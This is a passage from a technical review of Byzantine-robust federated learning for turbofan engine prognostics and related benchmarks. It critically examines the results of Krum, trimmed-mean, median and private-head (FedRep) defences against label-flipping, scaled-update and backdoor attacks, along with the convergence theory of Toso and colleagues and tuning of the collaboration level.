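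Most of this gain came from the clients with both kinds of fault, whose error fell from about 18.0 to 15.39. The error for clients with only compressor faults fell from about 15.0 to 14.65.

The explanation about heads also conflicts with the pooled result. The pooled model has one shared head for each prediction, and at 13.77 it was more accurate than FedRep, which has private heads. A single head can therefore work for both families of faults, although plain averaging did not produce a good one.

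Other methods that produce a single shared model seem to do better than plain averaging. Sorrenti and colleagues gave each of four clients a different C-MAPSS subset and tried five network designs. Compared with local-only training, plain averaging reduced the error of a recurrent network from 43.29 to 28.03 but raised that of a convolutional network from 37.77 to 46.78. FedCross, which circulates several models during training instead of one, beat local-only training with all five designs. So did SCAFFOLD, which corrects for clients' models drifting apart during local training. Private heads are therefore one of several effective remedies.

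On the two harder C-MAPSS subsets, which have six flight conditions, FedRep's advantage was small. Its error over five seeds was 19.59, against 20.33 for plain averaging, whose error varied between seeds by more than this difference. Mitra and colleagues suggest that private heads help with differences between clients, whereas here every client must model all six conditions itself.

### Robust rules under attack

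In the attack experiments, client 3 was Byzantine, and in one test client 4 was too. Three types of attack aimed to reduce the model's overall performance, using wrong fault labels or reversed and enlarged updates. The fourth was a backdoor, in which an abnormal reading from one temperature sensor causes the model to classify a failing engine as healthy. Its success rate is the share of test cases close to failure that are classified as healthy when that reading is present. A model trained without the attack also misses some failures, so a rate of a few per cent does not necessarily mean that the backdoor works.

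The table shows averages over five seeds, with one attacker unless noted otherwise. The trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median share a column because, with four clients, both ignore the highest and lowest values and average the middle two.

| Attack | Plain average | Trimmed mean or median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.59 | 16.72 | 18.65 |
| Wrong fault labels | 28.70 | 21.71 | 23.81 |
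| Reversed update, twice as long | 73.60 | 25.26 | 23.81 |
| Reversed update, ten times as long | 84.03 | 25.76 | 23.81 |
| The same, from two attackers | 84.03 | 84.03 | 23.97 |
| Backdoor: error | 16.86 | 17.35 | 19.61 |
| Backdoor: success rate | 94.9% | 49.8% | 6.4% |

The backdoor barely changed the error under plain averaging. Fault detection also looked good on normal inputs, with an F1 score of 0.891, but the score fell to 0.093 when the trigger was present. Mitra and colleagues use a significance test on five pairs of runs to support the claim that accuracy did not change. That test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so it could not have shown a significant difference at the usual 5% level. The small size of the difference, 0.27 cycles, is better evidence.

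Krum was the only rule that both kept the backdoor's success low and avoided collapse with two attackers. But it raised the error by about two cycles when nobody attacked. It also made fault detection worse. In the backdoor test, its F1 score on normal inputs was 0.822, against 0.891 for the other rules.

Mitra and colleagues say that a federated method has no value if it does worse than local-only training. With four clients, all of Krum's errors are above the local-only mean of 17.92. The trimmed mean and the median also do worse than local-only training under all the untargeted attacks. An airline that knew such an attack was under way would have done better to train alone.

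### How Krum chooses among four clients

With four clients and f = 1, Krum scores each update by the squared distance to its nearest neighbour. The two clients whose updates are closest together therefore always tie for the lowest score. The original rule of Blanchard and colleagues breaks the tie by choosing the client with the lower number.

Under that tie-break, the server could never select client 4, because any partner it has comes earlier in the list. Suppose client 3 is the attacker and sends an update far from the others. Krum then returns the update of client 1 or client 2, neither of which has data on fan faults. Client 4 is the only honest client that does, and its updates never reach the model. Mitra and colleagues write that Krum settled on clients from different subsets in different seeds, so their code may break ties differently. Even then, the tie-break does not depend on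 which client's data would improve the model more.

Krum's errors were identical under three different attacks, which suggests that it excluded the attacker completely each time and the honest clients trained the same way. The error averaged 23.81 over five seeds, but it was near 19 in four of them and about 41 in the fifth. Mitra and colleagues attribute the higher error to Krum choosing an honest client whose model fitted poorly.

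They also say that Krum consistently rejected the backdoored update. If it had, the backdoor runs should have ended with the same error as the runs with the other three attacks, but their error was 19.61. The poisoned update probably influenced Krum's choice in at least some rounds, either because Krum selected it or because it was another client's nearest neighbour. A change in the random numbers used for training could also explain the difference.

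Mitra and colleagues explain the identical results by saying that Krum depends on an update's direction and not its length. But Krum uses squared distances, which depend on both. If an attacker multiplies its update δ by α, its squared distance from another client's update x is

‖αδ − x‖² = α²‖δ‖² − 2α⟨δ, x⟩ + ‖x‖²

Suppose an honest update and the attacker's original update both have length 1 and point 60 degrees apart. Their squared distance is 1 if the attacker leaves its update alone, 7 if it multiplies the update by −2, and 111 if it multiplies it by −10. The results for −2 and −10 match because both increase the distance enough for Krum to reject the attacker's update.

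Krum also withstood two attackers when the server had prepared for only one, because the attackers' updates were so long. Each attacker reversed its own update and enlarged it tenfold, without coordinating with the other. The enlargement made the squared distance between the two updates a hundred times larger, so they could not be the closest pair. If the attackers had sent nearly identical updates, those would have been the closest pair in every round, and Krum would have chosen one of them each time. The 23.97 in the table is therefore weak evidence of how Krum would perform against attackers who cooperate.

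Honest clients' updates also differ in length. An update close to zero has a squared distance of about 1 from any update of length 1, while two updates of length 1 that point 75 degrees apart have a squared distance of about 1.5. A client with little left to learn sends a short update, so it is likely to belong to the closest pair, while the updates of clients with more to correct are farther apart.

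Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that Krum's original guarantee requires at least five clients for one attacker, so their four-client results are empirical. They present their six-client experiment with f = 1 as meeting the requirement. It has enough clients, but the theorem of Blanchard and colleagues also requires honest updates to come from the same distribution and lie close to the true gradient. The first condition fails when clients have different fault types. The second, for n = 6 and f = 1, requires the gradient to be more than about 4.1 times as long as an honest update's typical distance from it. If the honest updates' deviations are independent, two of them would typically need a cosine similarity above about 0.94. The clustering experiment's single group does not show that the clients were this similar, because its threshold was 0.5.

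The version of Krum that Allouah and colleagues analysed has a guarantee for four clients with heterogeneous data. But their formula gives a robustness coefficient of 9 for n = 4 and f = 1, which is too loose to ensure a useful model.

### Private heads under the backdoor

Private heads had blocked some simple backdoors in image classifiers, but they did not reliably block the attack here. With FedRep alone, the attack succeeded on 63.3% of triggered cases for the three honest clients and on 61.6% for the attacker's own model. The honest clients had trained their heads on clean data, so the poison must have reached them through the shared encoder.

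Mitra and colleagues then replaced encoder averaging with Krum and kept the heads private. The table shows the honest clients' results for each seed and the round from which they took the final model.

| Seed | FedRep: round | FedRep: attack success | With Krum: round | With Krum: attack success | With Krum: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 47 | 81.4% | 16 | 6.4% | 17.95 |
| 43 | 11 | 14.1% | 14 | 0.6% | 17.27 |
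| 44 | 45 | 100.0% | 22 | 3.8% | 18.95 |
| 45 | 35 | 61.2% | 19 | 2.4% | 16.34 |
| 46 | 21 | 59.9% | 16 | 0.6% | 17.64 |
| Mean | 31.8 | 63.3% | 17.4 | 2.8% | 17.63 |

FedRep's attack success ranged from 14.1% to 100%. It was lower when the chosen round came early, before the backdoor had fully developed, but the researchers warn against treating this as protection. Across the five seeds, the correlation between the chosen round and the success rate is about 0.9.

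The same warning applies to the combination, whose chosen rounds all fall between 14 and 22. Stopping earlier may explain some of its advantage over FedRep, but probably not most of it, since FedRep had a success rate of 59.9% at round 21 and the combination had 3.8% at round 22. However, these results come from different seeds, and Mitra and colleagues do not report how the combination performs after all 50 rounds.

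The researchers chose which round to report for each method by its score on the test data, which penalises overestimating an engine's life more than underestimating it. An airline could not do this because it would not have the other airlines' test data. The researchers argue that the comparisons are still fair because they chose the round in the same way for every method. However, choosing the best round favours methods whose results fluctuate more from round to round. Krum's results may fluctuate more than those of averaging because each round depends on one client. Sorrenti and colleagues add that a few large errors can dominate this score. They evaluated every model at the final round and advise anyone who wants to stop earlier to set aside validation data.

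*Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics* (Landau, de Pater and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative for airlines. Each airline tests the shared model on some of its own flights and reports only the error, and the server keeps the model from the round with the lowest total error. This avoids using test data, though a Byzantine client could report a false error.

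### The accuracy cost of the combination

Under the same backdoor attack, FedRep alone had an error of 15.79 cycles, and the combination had an error of 17.63. Mitra and colleagues consider this increase of about 1.8 cycles modest given the protection the combination provides.

The combination compares less favourably with local-only training. Clients that trained alone had an average error of about 16.5 on their own kinds of engine, and the researchers tested the combination the same way. If the two figures are comparable, the combination's average error was about 1.1 cycles higher, and only one of its five seeds, at 16.34, did better than local-only training. A client that trains alone also cannot receive a backdoor from anyone else. The size of the difference is uncertain because the local-only figures are approximate. Choosing the combination's best round on test data may also have given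 it an advantage, if the local-only models simply trained for their full 50 epochs.

The private heads seemed to recover some of the accuracy that Krum lost. Under the same attack, Krum had an error of 19.61 cycles with a fully shared model and 17.63 with private heads. Mitra and colleagues decline to make this comparison because they tested the shared model on both kinds of engine together. For a single shared model, though, this usually gives almost the same result as averaging the errors on the two subsets. Plain averaging, for example, has an error of 17.95 by the first method and 17.93 by the second. The change of test could explain the whole difference between 19.61 and 17.63 only if Krum's shared model had errors of about 9 on one subset and 26 on the other, and even a model trained on all the engines of one subset did not get close to 9.

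Mitra and colleagues tested private heads with Krum only under attack, so we don't know how much the combination reduces performance when every client is honest. An airline would need that figure to decide whether to join, because it would have to keep the defence running all the time.

### Six clients and harder data

The researchers repeated the attack experiments with six clients, three for each subset, and separately with four clients on the two C-MAPSS subsets that have six flight conditions. The table compares the results.

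| Measure and method | Four clients | Six clients | Four clients, harder data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with no attacker: plain average | 16.59 | 16.50 | 20.33 |
| Error with no attacker: Krum | 18.65 | 18.37 | 23.59 |
| Error with two attackers: trimmed mean | 84.03 | 84.02 | 87.09 |
| Error with two attackers: median | 84.03 | 37.27 | 87.09 |
| Error with two attackers: Krum | 23.97 | 20.56 | 31.63 |
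| Backdoor success: plain average | 94.9% | 45.8% | 99.9% |
| Backdoor success: trimmed mean | 49.8% | 18.2% | 92.6% |
| Backdoor success: median | 49.8% | 11.6% | 92.6% |
| Backdoor success: Krum | 6.4% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Backdoor success: FedRep with Krum | 2.8% | 4.2% | 14.7% |

Even with no attacker, Krum increased prediction error in all three settings, with the largest increase, 3.3 cycles, on the harder data. Krum also detected faults less well on that data. In the backdoor test, its F1 score on normal inputs was 0.692, compared with 0.830 for plain averaging.

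Mitra and colleagues say the combination defends against the backdoor strictly better than either private heads or Krum alone, but the other two settings do not support this. With six clients, the backdoor succeeded less often against Krum alone, and on the harder data the combination's advantage was much smaller than the variation between seeds. Most of the protection seems to come from Krum, while the private heads mainly improve accuracy. The paper does not report the combination's prediction errors in these two settings, so it is unclear whether the loss of accuracy shrinks with more clients.

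The six-client results also make the median look more attractive. With six clients, it no longer coincides with the trimmed mean, and it reduced the backdoor's success rate from 45.8% to 11.6%. Its error was 16.48, compared with 18.90 for Krum, so an airline that can accept a somewhat higher backdoor risk would give up much less accuracy with the median. However, the median gave almost no protection on the harder data.

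All of these results concern an attacker that used a fixed trigger and did not adapt to the defence. Such tests are common in this field. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences in *Decoding FL Defenses* and found that 40% used simplistic attacks, which can make a defence look more robust than it is. Mitra and colleagues say they do not claim protection against adaptive attackers, and they cite work by Foroughi and colleagues in which an attack on a few layers got past Multi-Krum and succeeded up to 97% of the time.

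### Discarded updates or a small encoder

The paper gives two explanations for the lost accuracy. One is that Krum keeps only one of the four encoder updates in each round. The other is that the encoder is too small to make up for the updates Krum discards. If the second is right, a larger encoder should lose less accuracy, but the paper does not test one.

The results they did obtain count against the second explanation. The same small network reached 13.77 when trained on pooled data, and FedRep reached 15.02 with the same encoder when the server averaged all four updates, so the encoder has enough capacity to do much better than 17.63. A larger encoder cannot learn from updates that the server discards, and it might overfit more if its training depends on one client's 50 engines. In the two-feature example, the encoder was exactly the right size and still never learned the minority's feature.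 Krum also performed badly in Benjamin and colleagues' tests on larger image models, including pre-trained ones.

The first explanation can account for the combination doing worse than local-only training. Suppose Krum selected client 1 in every round. The shared encoder would then be one that client 1 could have trained alone, and the other three clients would each fit two heads of 65 parameters on top of it. Clients 3 and 4 would have to predict fan faults using features learned from engines that never had them. If they had trained alone, they could have fitted the whole network to their own data.

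Using one client's model per round does less harm if the choice rotates. In the experiments of Landau and colleagues, six airlines each had data from one engine. In some tests, the server kept only the best model each round, judged by its error on other airlines' validation data rather than by its distance from the other models. With no noise added to the data, averaging gave an error of 9.9 flights. Keeping only the best model raised this to 11.6 when every airline tested every model, and to 12.2 when one randomly chosen airline tested each model. Both errors are well below the mean of 15.8 for airlines training alone, although one airline did better alone, with an error of 8.6.

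The choice rotated among the airlines, at least in the runs for which Landau and colleagues recorded it. With a little noise in two airlines' data, the server selected each of the six airlines at least once in 50 rounds, one of them 17 times and another only once. With a lot of noise, it never selected one of the two noisy airlines. With that much noise, selection had a lower error than averaging when every airline tested every model, 9.5 compared with 12.3.

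Landau and colleagues designed this method for faulty sensors, and an attacker could report false errors for other airlines' models. When every airline tests every model, the server uses the median of the reported errors, which limits the damage as long as most airlines are honest. Airlines also have to share their models with one another, which can reveal information about their data.

Another option is to keep more than one update per round, as Multi-Krum does. Blanchard and colleagues gave a guarantee for a version that picks m updates one at a time, but it requires n − m to exceed 2f + 2, so averaging three updates while tolerating one attacker would take at least eight clients. Mixing each update with its nearest neighbours before Krum chooses would also keep more of the other clients' contributions. Mitra and colleagues tried neither option. They also did not combine private heads with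 the trimmed mean or the median, which barely reduced accuracy when every client was honest.

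## Robust aggregation applied only to the shared representation

In the turbofan experiments, combining private heads with Krum blocked a backdoor but reduced accuracy. Toso and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case that such a loss is avoidable. They prove that if one encoder suits every honest client, the clients' encoder updates become more alike during training, which leaves less for a robust rule to discard by mistake. However, the proof's conditions are hard to meet when only a few clients need a feature.

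### The algorithm

Each round follows the same order as in FedRep, but every honest client draws two separate batches of τ examples:

1. The client fits its head to one batch. The head is linear, so the client can solve for the best one exactly.
2. It uses the other batch to compute gᵢ, the gradient of its error with respect to the encoder's parameters B.
3. It blends this gradient with those from earlier rounds, mᵢ ← β·mᵢ + (1 − β)·gᵢ, and sends mᵢ to the server.
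4. The server applies a robust rule F and takes a step of size η, B ← B − η·F(m₁, …, mₙ).

Using separate batches for the head and the encoder keeps noise fitted by the head from entering the encoder's gradient. Combining gradients over several rounds averages out chance differences between batches, which would otherwise make honest clients look less alike than they are. The theorem covers any (f, κ)-robust aggregation rule.

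### Why honest updates become alike

Client i's encoder gradient is

gᵢ = (2/τ) Σ J(x)ᵀ hᵢᵀ (hᵢφ(x) − y)

where the sum runs over the batch, and J(x) describes how the features of x respond to small changes in B. The last factor is the client's remaining error on that example. If one encoder fits every client and the current encoder is close to it, a freshly fitted head leaves little error apart from noise in the labels. All the honest gradients are then short, so they cannot lie far apart. Toso and colleagues use exactly this fact, bounding heterogeneity by the average squared length of the honest gradients. The updates agree because they shrink, and they need not point the same way.

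In one version of the two-feature example, there are six honest majority clients, two minority clients, and two Byzantine clients that copy the majority's message. If they all share one linear model θ instead of having private heads, client i's gradient is θ − θᵢ*, where θᵢ* is the model that fits its own data. The majority and minority gradients then differ by the same amount at every θ, so heterogeneity stays at 0.375 throughout training. With private heads, it starts at 0.086 and would be zero if the encoder had learned both features.

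### The convergence bound

Toso and colleagues measure progress by the squared length of the honest clients' average encoder gradient, averaged over T rounds. With high probability, this quantity is at most the sum of four terms, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the table, p is the number of encoder parameters, r the number of features, q the number of outputs, σ² the variance of the label noise and s² the variance of the gradient noise. The factor c depends on the size of the predictions and on the label noise.

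| Term | Source of the error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₀/√T | Distance of the starting point from a solution | More rounds |
| κ·c·p/(τ(n − f)) | Limited data for learning the encoder | More examples or more honest clients |
| κ·σ²·max(p, rq)/τ | Noise in each client's own labels | More examples per client |
| (κ + κ² + (1 + κ)/(n − f))·s²/√T | Gradients computed on random batches | More rounds |

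All four terms go to zero with enough rounds and examples, but training a single model robustly has no such guarantee. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for that case with an extra term, κ times the average squared distance between the honest clients' true models. More rounds or more data do not reduce this term. In the two-feature example, a single model trained with Krum would settle on the majority's labels, where the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss is 0.125. This equals the heterogeneity of 0.375 multiplied by 1/3, the lowest possible κ for ten clients and f = 2.

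The third term in the table is the penalty for robustness that remains even with private heads. For a fixed κ, it does not fall as more honest clients join, because Byzantine clients can hide within the chance variation between honest updates, which depends on how much data each client has. The best κ is roughly f/n, so adding clients helps if the number of attackers stays the same, but not if it grows in proportion.

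The bound is also too loose to predict accuracy for a real network. In the CIFAR-10 experiments described below, one convolutional layer of the encoder has 102,400 weights, and each client has 500 training images.

### Features that few clients use

The theorem requires the honest clients to be diverse, which Toso and colleagues measure by a quantity they call μ₃. With the true heads held fixed, some small changes to the true encoder affect the honest clients' predictions more than others, and μ₃ is the average squared effect of the unit-size change that affects them least. If μ₃ is zero, some change to the encoder cannot be detected from any honest client's data.

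In the two-feature example with two Byzantine copies, μ₃ is 0.25, because a change to column 2 affects only two of the eight honest clients. The theorem also places an upper limit on κ, which is proportional to

1 / (1/μ₃ + 1/μ₃²) = 1/(4 + 16) = 1/20

The remaining constants make the limit much smaller, and κ is at least 1/3 for any rule, so the theorem does not apply. This is consistent with all four rules losing feature 2 in this example.

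In general, with the constants given in the appendix, the theorem requires κ to be below about 1/70,000, even if every other quantity is as favourable as possible. Since κ is at least f/(n − 2f), the server would need more than 70,000 clients for each Byzantine one. The theorem therefore covers none of the paper's own experiments, in which κ is at least 0.11. The method may still work with fewer clients, because constants in such proofs are often far from tight.

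A simple calculation gives a more realistic limit. Suppose that m of the n − f honest clients still send the same correction for a feature and the others send zeros. The ratio of heterogeneity to the squared length of the honest average is then (n − f − m)/m. A robust rule is sure to move the encoder in the right direction only if κ times this ratio is below 1. For the lowest possible κ, this simplifies to

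m > f

so more than f honest clients must use the feature. In the example, m and f are both 2 and the ratio is 3, so the guarantee just fails.

A known limit on all robust algorithms, cited by Toso and colleagues in their paper on single-model regression, leads to the same conclusion. If heterogeneity can be as large as B² times the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient, the largest tolerable share of Byzantine clients is 1/(2 + B²). With B² = 3, this is one fifth, or two clients in ten.

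The theorem's limit on κ is much stricter for rare features, because it falls with the square of μ₃. If 1% of honest clients use a feature, the factor is about 1/10,100. By the simpler calculation, ten such clients among 1,000 could preserve the feature against nine attackers if the server's rule had the lowest possible κ.

For a single model, Toso and colleagues replace the limit on κ with a requirement for more data. If inputs are scaled alike for all clients, changing the single model changes every client's expected gradient by the same amount. Only sampling noise then makes heterogeneity grow with the average gradient, so larger batches reduce B². With private heads, each client's gradient is multiplied by its own head, so the same flaw in the encoder produces different gradients for different clients. In the two-feature example, B² therefore stays at 3 however much data the clients have.

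The same arithmetic may explain part of the loss in the turbofan tests, where one honest client with data on fan faults faced one attacker.

### The remaining assumptions

The central assumption is that one encoder fits every client, so that each client's labels equal a linear function of the shared features plus noise. If two clients need different encoders, their errors do not shrink to the noise level, and a permanent error term from heterogeneity can return.

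Toso and colleagues also assume that training starts close to the true encoder and stays close to it. The permitted distance shrinks with μ₃. They do not rule out Byzantine clients pushing the encoder out of this region, so the theorem describes the final stage of training better than the beginning. A good pre-trained encoder might help training start close enough. They also assume that clients fit their heads exactly, and leave inexact heads to future work. This assumption is less troubling because a linear head takes little compute to fit.

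The diversity condition is also a problem for neural networks. The image encoders in the experiments use ReLU activations, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights and bias that feed a hidden unit and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the network's output unchanged for any client's data, so μ₃ is exactly zero for these encoders.

The theorem requires μ₃ to exceed a positive threshold, so that refitting the heads cannot cancel the pull towards the true encoder. Even the linear encoder in the two-feature example fails this condition. If we multiply the true encoder by 1.1, each client can divide its head by 1.1 and still fit its data perfectly, so nothing pulls the encoder back.

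Rescaling does no harm, because the new encoder serves the clients just as well. FedRep's guarantee for linear models allows for rescaling, since it concerns only whether the encoder recovers the space that the features span. A similar theorem for neural networks may be possible, because honest clients' gradients vanish at any encoder that fits them all, but Toso and colleagues have not proved one.

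### An earlier proof and its shared-minimum assumption

Mishchenko and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that private parameters can allow exact convergence despite heterogeneous data and Byzantine clients. Their clients also fit private parameters before computing a gradient for the shared ones, but they start these private parameters from scratch each time, so they don't need to store anything between rounds.

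Their main assumption is that one setting of the shared parameters lets every client reach the lowest loss it could achieve with any parameters. The proof also requires that the pull towards this setting grows with distance from it, that gradient noise vanishes along with the gradients, and that the share of Byzantine clients is small enough. The expected squared distance to this setting then shrinks by a constant factor each round. Toso and colleagues later allow noise that does not vanish and calculate how much data is needed to reduce its effect.

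The shared-minimum assumption arguably removes most of the difficulty. If every honest gradient is zero at the same point, heterogeneity is also zero there, and an (f, κ)-robust rule makes no error, whether or not any parameters are private. Mishchenko and colleagues note that some robust methods for a single shared model converge to an exact solution if the model has enough parameters to fit all clients. Private parameters make the assumption easier to satisfy, but the rest of the proof does not depend on them.

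Mishchenko and colleagues also prove that some division into shared and private parameters always satisfies the assumption. Their proof makes every parameter private, which they acknowledge is trivial because the clients then no longer collaborate. The useful question is how many parameters can remain shared, and they leave it to future work.

Their experiments without attackers suggest that the best choice of what to keep private depends on the task. For recognising landmarks in photographs, a private output layer raised accuracy from 51.43% to 55.20%. Private adapters, which are small trainable additions to a network, raised it to 64.93%, and every client then fitted its training data perfectly. For predicting the next word in programming forum posts, the private output layer did slightly better than adapters, with 24.92% accuracy against 24.80%, while the fully shared model reached 23.82%.

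### Experiments on images and school scores

Toso and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, divided among 100 clients with two classes each, and on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each writer is a client. Fifty honest clients and five Byzantine ones took part in each round. The server mixed each update with its nearest neighbours and then applied Krum or the trimmed mean. The baseline applied the same rules to a single model shared by all clients.

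Toso and colleagues ran the mimic attack and A Little Is Enough, an attack in which the Byzantine clients send the honest clients' average shifted by 1.5 standard deviations in every parameter. The table shows accuracy on the honest clients' own test data under the mimic attack, averaged over three seeds.

| Dataset and rule | Single shared model | Private heads |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Krum | 46.39% | 88.50% |
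| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 47.17% | 88.54% |
| FEMNIST, Krum | 70.34% | 92.43% |
| FEMNIST, trimmed mean | 70.66% | 92.51% |

Across both attacks, private heads gained 38.3 to 42.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 18.9 to 22.1 points on FEMNIST. The choice of rule made little difference.

These models were trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which the theorem does not cover. Toso and colleagues extended their theory to classifiers that learn class probabilities by minimising squared error. If the probability of the most likely class always exceeds that of the next by at least γ, the share of examples on which the classifier differs from the best possible one is at most 2/γ² times its average squared prediction error. For γ = 0.5, this factor is 8. Models trained with squared error scored within 0.7 points of the cross-entropy models on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 to 1.7 points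 higher on FEMNIST.

The third test was to predict pupils' exam scores in 139 London schools, with each school as a client. Twenty honest schools and five Byzantine clients took part in each round. The table shows the mean squared error. For comparison, always predicting the overall average gives an error of 0.99, and predicting each school's own average gives 0.88.

| Rule and attack | Single shared model | Private heads |
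|---|---|---|
| Krum, shifted average | 0.761 | 0.632 |
| Krum, mimic | 0.653 | 0.630 |
| Trimmed mean, shifted average | 0.767 | 0.632 |
| Trimmed mean, mimic | 0.653 | 0.630 |

Under the mimic attack, private heads reduced the error by only about 3.5%, a difference no larger than the variation between seeds. Under the shifted-average attack, they reduced it by about 17%. This pattern fits the theory because the size of the shift depends on how much honest updates differ, so the attack weakens if private heads make those updates more alike. But each school's head may also have compensated for damage to the encoder.

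### How much comes from private heads alone

The single shared model is a weak baseline on CIFAR-10. Each client has only two classes, so a private head that ignored the image and always predicted the same one could score 50%, more than the shared model's 46% to 47%.

In FedRep's original tests, which split the data the same way but used plain averaging and had no attackers, private heads raised accuracy by about 45 points. Toso and colleagues report slightly smaller gains, so private heads alone could account for all of them. Clients that trained alone in the FedRep tests reached 89.79%, above the 88.5% reached by private heads with robust aggregation. The two sets of experiments trained their models differently, but on this evidence an honest client would gain nothing by joining.

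Toso and colleagues do not report results for local-only training or for private heads with plain averaging, in the main text or the appendix. Their results therefore do not show how much the robust rule lowers accuracy or whether the shared encoder still helps. CIFAR-100 with 20 classes per client would be a more revealing test, because FedRep beat local-only training there by about 15 points, and discarding useful encoder updates could reduce that lead.

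The gain on FEMNIST is harder to attribute to private heads alone. In the experiments of Mishchenko and colleagues, which had no attackers, a private output layer raised accuracy on FEMNIST only from 93.18% to 93.58%. The shared model of Toso and colleagues reached just 70% to 73%. Either the attacks and the robust rule greatly reduced its accuracy, and private heads prevented that loss, or the shared model was poorly trained to begin with. Running the same shared model without attackers would show which explanation is right. A plot for FEMNIST includes a curve for training without an attack, but the paper does not explain which method produced it.

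The most encouraging result in that plot is for the mimic attack with only ten honest clients and five Byzantine ones per round. Private heads still reached about 90% accuracy, while the shared model's accuracy fell sharply. κ is at least 1 in this setting, so the method can perform well outside the theorem's limits.

None of these experiments isolates a feature that only a few clients use. On CIFAR-10, each round had 50 honest clients, and about ten of them held any given class, twice the number of attackers. Toso and colleagues also report only averages over clients.

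### Attacks on the encoder that remain untested

Both attacks use updates close to those honest clients send, and neither was designed to exploit private heads. Toso and colleagues did not test backdoors, but the adaptive backdoor of Lyu and colleagues defeated FedRep even with trimmed-mean aggregation.

The theorem offers little protection against backdoors. Its diversity assumption, a positive μ₃, means that every change to the encoder affects honest clients' predictions on their own data. If this held strongly and the encoder converged to the true one, the encoder could not contain a backdoor. But an attacker looks for a change that has almost no effect on clean data. Where such a change exists, μ₃ is close to zero, and the limit on κ is too strict for any practical rule to meet.

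## Choosing how much each client collaborates

With private heads, clients share all of the encoder and none of the head. A client could instead collaborate partially on the whole model, relying less on the others when it has plenty of data or when many of them may be Byzantine. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, worked out how far a client should go. Each client i keeps its own model θ and minimises

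(1 − λ) · Lᵢ(θ) + λ · L̄(θ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on its own data and L̄ is the honest clients' average loss. The number λ is the collaboration level. At λ = 0 the client trains alone, and at λ = 1 every honest client has the same goal, as in ordinary federated training.

No client can compute L̄, because none knows which of the others are honest. In each round, client i therefore sends its model to all the others, and they return their gradients for that model. Client i combines these gradients with a robust rule F, then updates its model with (1 − λ) times its own gradient plus λ times the output of F. Since every client acts as its own server, n clients exchange about n² gradients per round. The researchers acknowledge that this is inefficient and use the algorithm mainly to study the trade-off.

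If F is (f, κ)-robust and heterogeneity is at most G², the squared error of F's output is at most κG². The client multiplies that output by λ, so the squared error in its step is at most λ²κG², and halving λ cuts this bound to a quarter. For strongly convex losses, Allouah and colleagues proved that a loss of this order can remain no matter how long training runs. But collaboration reduces the sampling error from having only m examples. The bound on this error is proportional to 1/√m for a client that trains alone and to 1/√(m(n − f)) for one that collaborates fully.

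### The best level for estimating a mean

In the simplest version of the problem, each client wants to know the mean of its own distribution. It has m samples with variance σ², so its sample average has an expected squared error of s = σ²/m. It then takes (1 − λ) times its own average plus λ times the output of F. If the honest clients' true means have variance h and there are many clients, the squared error, averaged over the honest clients, is at most about

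(1 − λ)²·s + λ²·h + λ²·κ·(s + h)

The first term is the client's own sampling error. The second is the bias from using clients with different means. The third is the damage Byzantine clients can do, which depends on s + h because honest averages differ both by chance and because their true means differ. The published bound is three times as large because it covers each client separately, but the factor of 3 does not change the best λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

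λ* = s / ((1 + κ)(s + h))

The researchers' default simulation had 600 clients, 100 of them Byzantine, with 20 samples each. The standard deviation was 15 within a client and 2 between clients' true means, so s = 225/20 = 11.25 and h = 4. They set κ to f/(n − 2f), the lowest possible value, which is 0.25 here. The best λ is then 11.25/(1.25 · 15.25), or about 0.59. With no attackers and plain averaging, κ is zero and the best λ is about 0.74. The table shows the error from the formula above at four levels.

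| Collaboration level | No attackers | 100 Byzantine clients, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| 0.59 | 3.28 | 4.61 |
| 0.74 | 2.95 | 5.04 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 7.81 |

The formula is quadratic in λ, so full collaboration is worse than training alone exactly when the best λ is below one half. With 150 Byzantine clients, κ is 0.5 and the best λ is about 0.49, so full collaboration is slightly worse. The best λ still reduces the error by about 49% compared with training alone. Allouah and colleagues found a 50% reduction in the simulation, where attackers reversed the sign of what they sent.

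Clients with unusual data should collaborate less. In the default setting, a client whose true mean equals the honest average should use a λ of about 0.75, but one whose mean lies three standard deviations away should use about 0.22. Clients don't know this distance, so in practice each would have to test several values of λ on held-out data.

The best collaboration level, λ, also depends heavily on κ. In the simulation, the clients mixed each value with its nearest neighbours and then took a trimmed mean. The proved upper bound on κ for this method is about 4.6, and with that value the best λ would be only 0.13. But the best levels in the simulation followed the trends predicted with κ = 0.25, so a client that relied on the proved bound would probably have lost most of the benefit of collaborating.

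### When training alone wins

For classification with two classes, Allouah and colleagues derived an approximate formula:

λ* ≈ (√(P/m) − Φ) / ((f/n)·G²), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here P measures the model's complexity, and Φ measures how far the client's data distribution is from the honest average. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. If Φ exceeds √(P/m), the best λ is zero and the client should train alone. For P = 20 and Φ = 0.2, this happens when the client has more than about 500 examples. Below that number, more attackers or greater heterogeneity reduce the best λ but don't change the point at which collaboration stops helping.

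The formula is less useful when there are few attackers. As f approaches zero, it gives either full collaboration or none, because the underlying bound becomes linear in λ. The mean-estimation example had no attackers, yet its best collaboration level was 0.74, so this all-or-nothing result seems to come from the approximation.

The experiments used 20 clients on MNIST and on a dataset of phishing and legitimate web pages, again with attackers that reversed their updates. With nine Byzantine clients, full collaboration gave accuracy below 50% on the clients' own test data. No rule could have guaranteed much in that case, since κ is at least 9/2 = 4.5. The lower bound is only 0.21 with three Byzantine clients and 0.75 with six. In both cases, an intermediate λ gave the best accuracy on MNIST when clients had few examples. On the phishing data, the more examples each client had, the fewer attackers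 it took to make local-only training better than full collaboration.

The researchers identified the best λ in retrospect, so these results show how much a well-chosen level of collaboration could help. A client with very few examples has the most to gain from collaboration but little data for choosing λ.

### A personal model tied to a shared one

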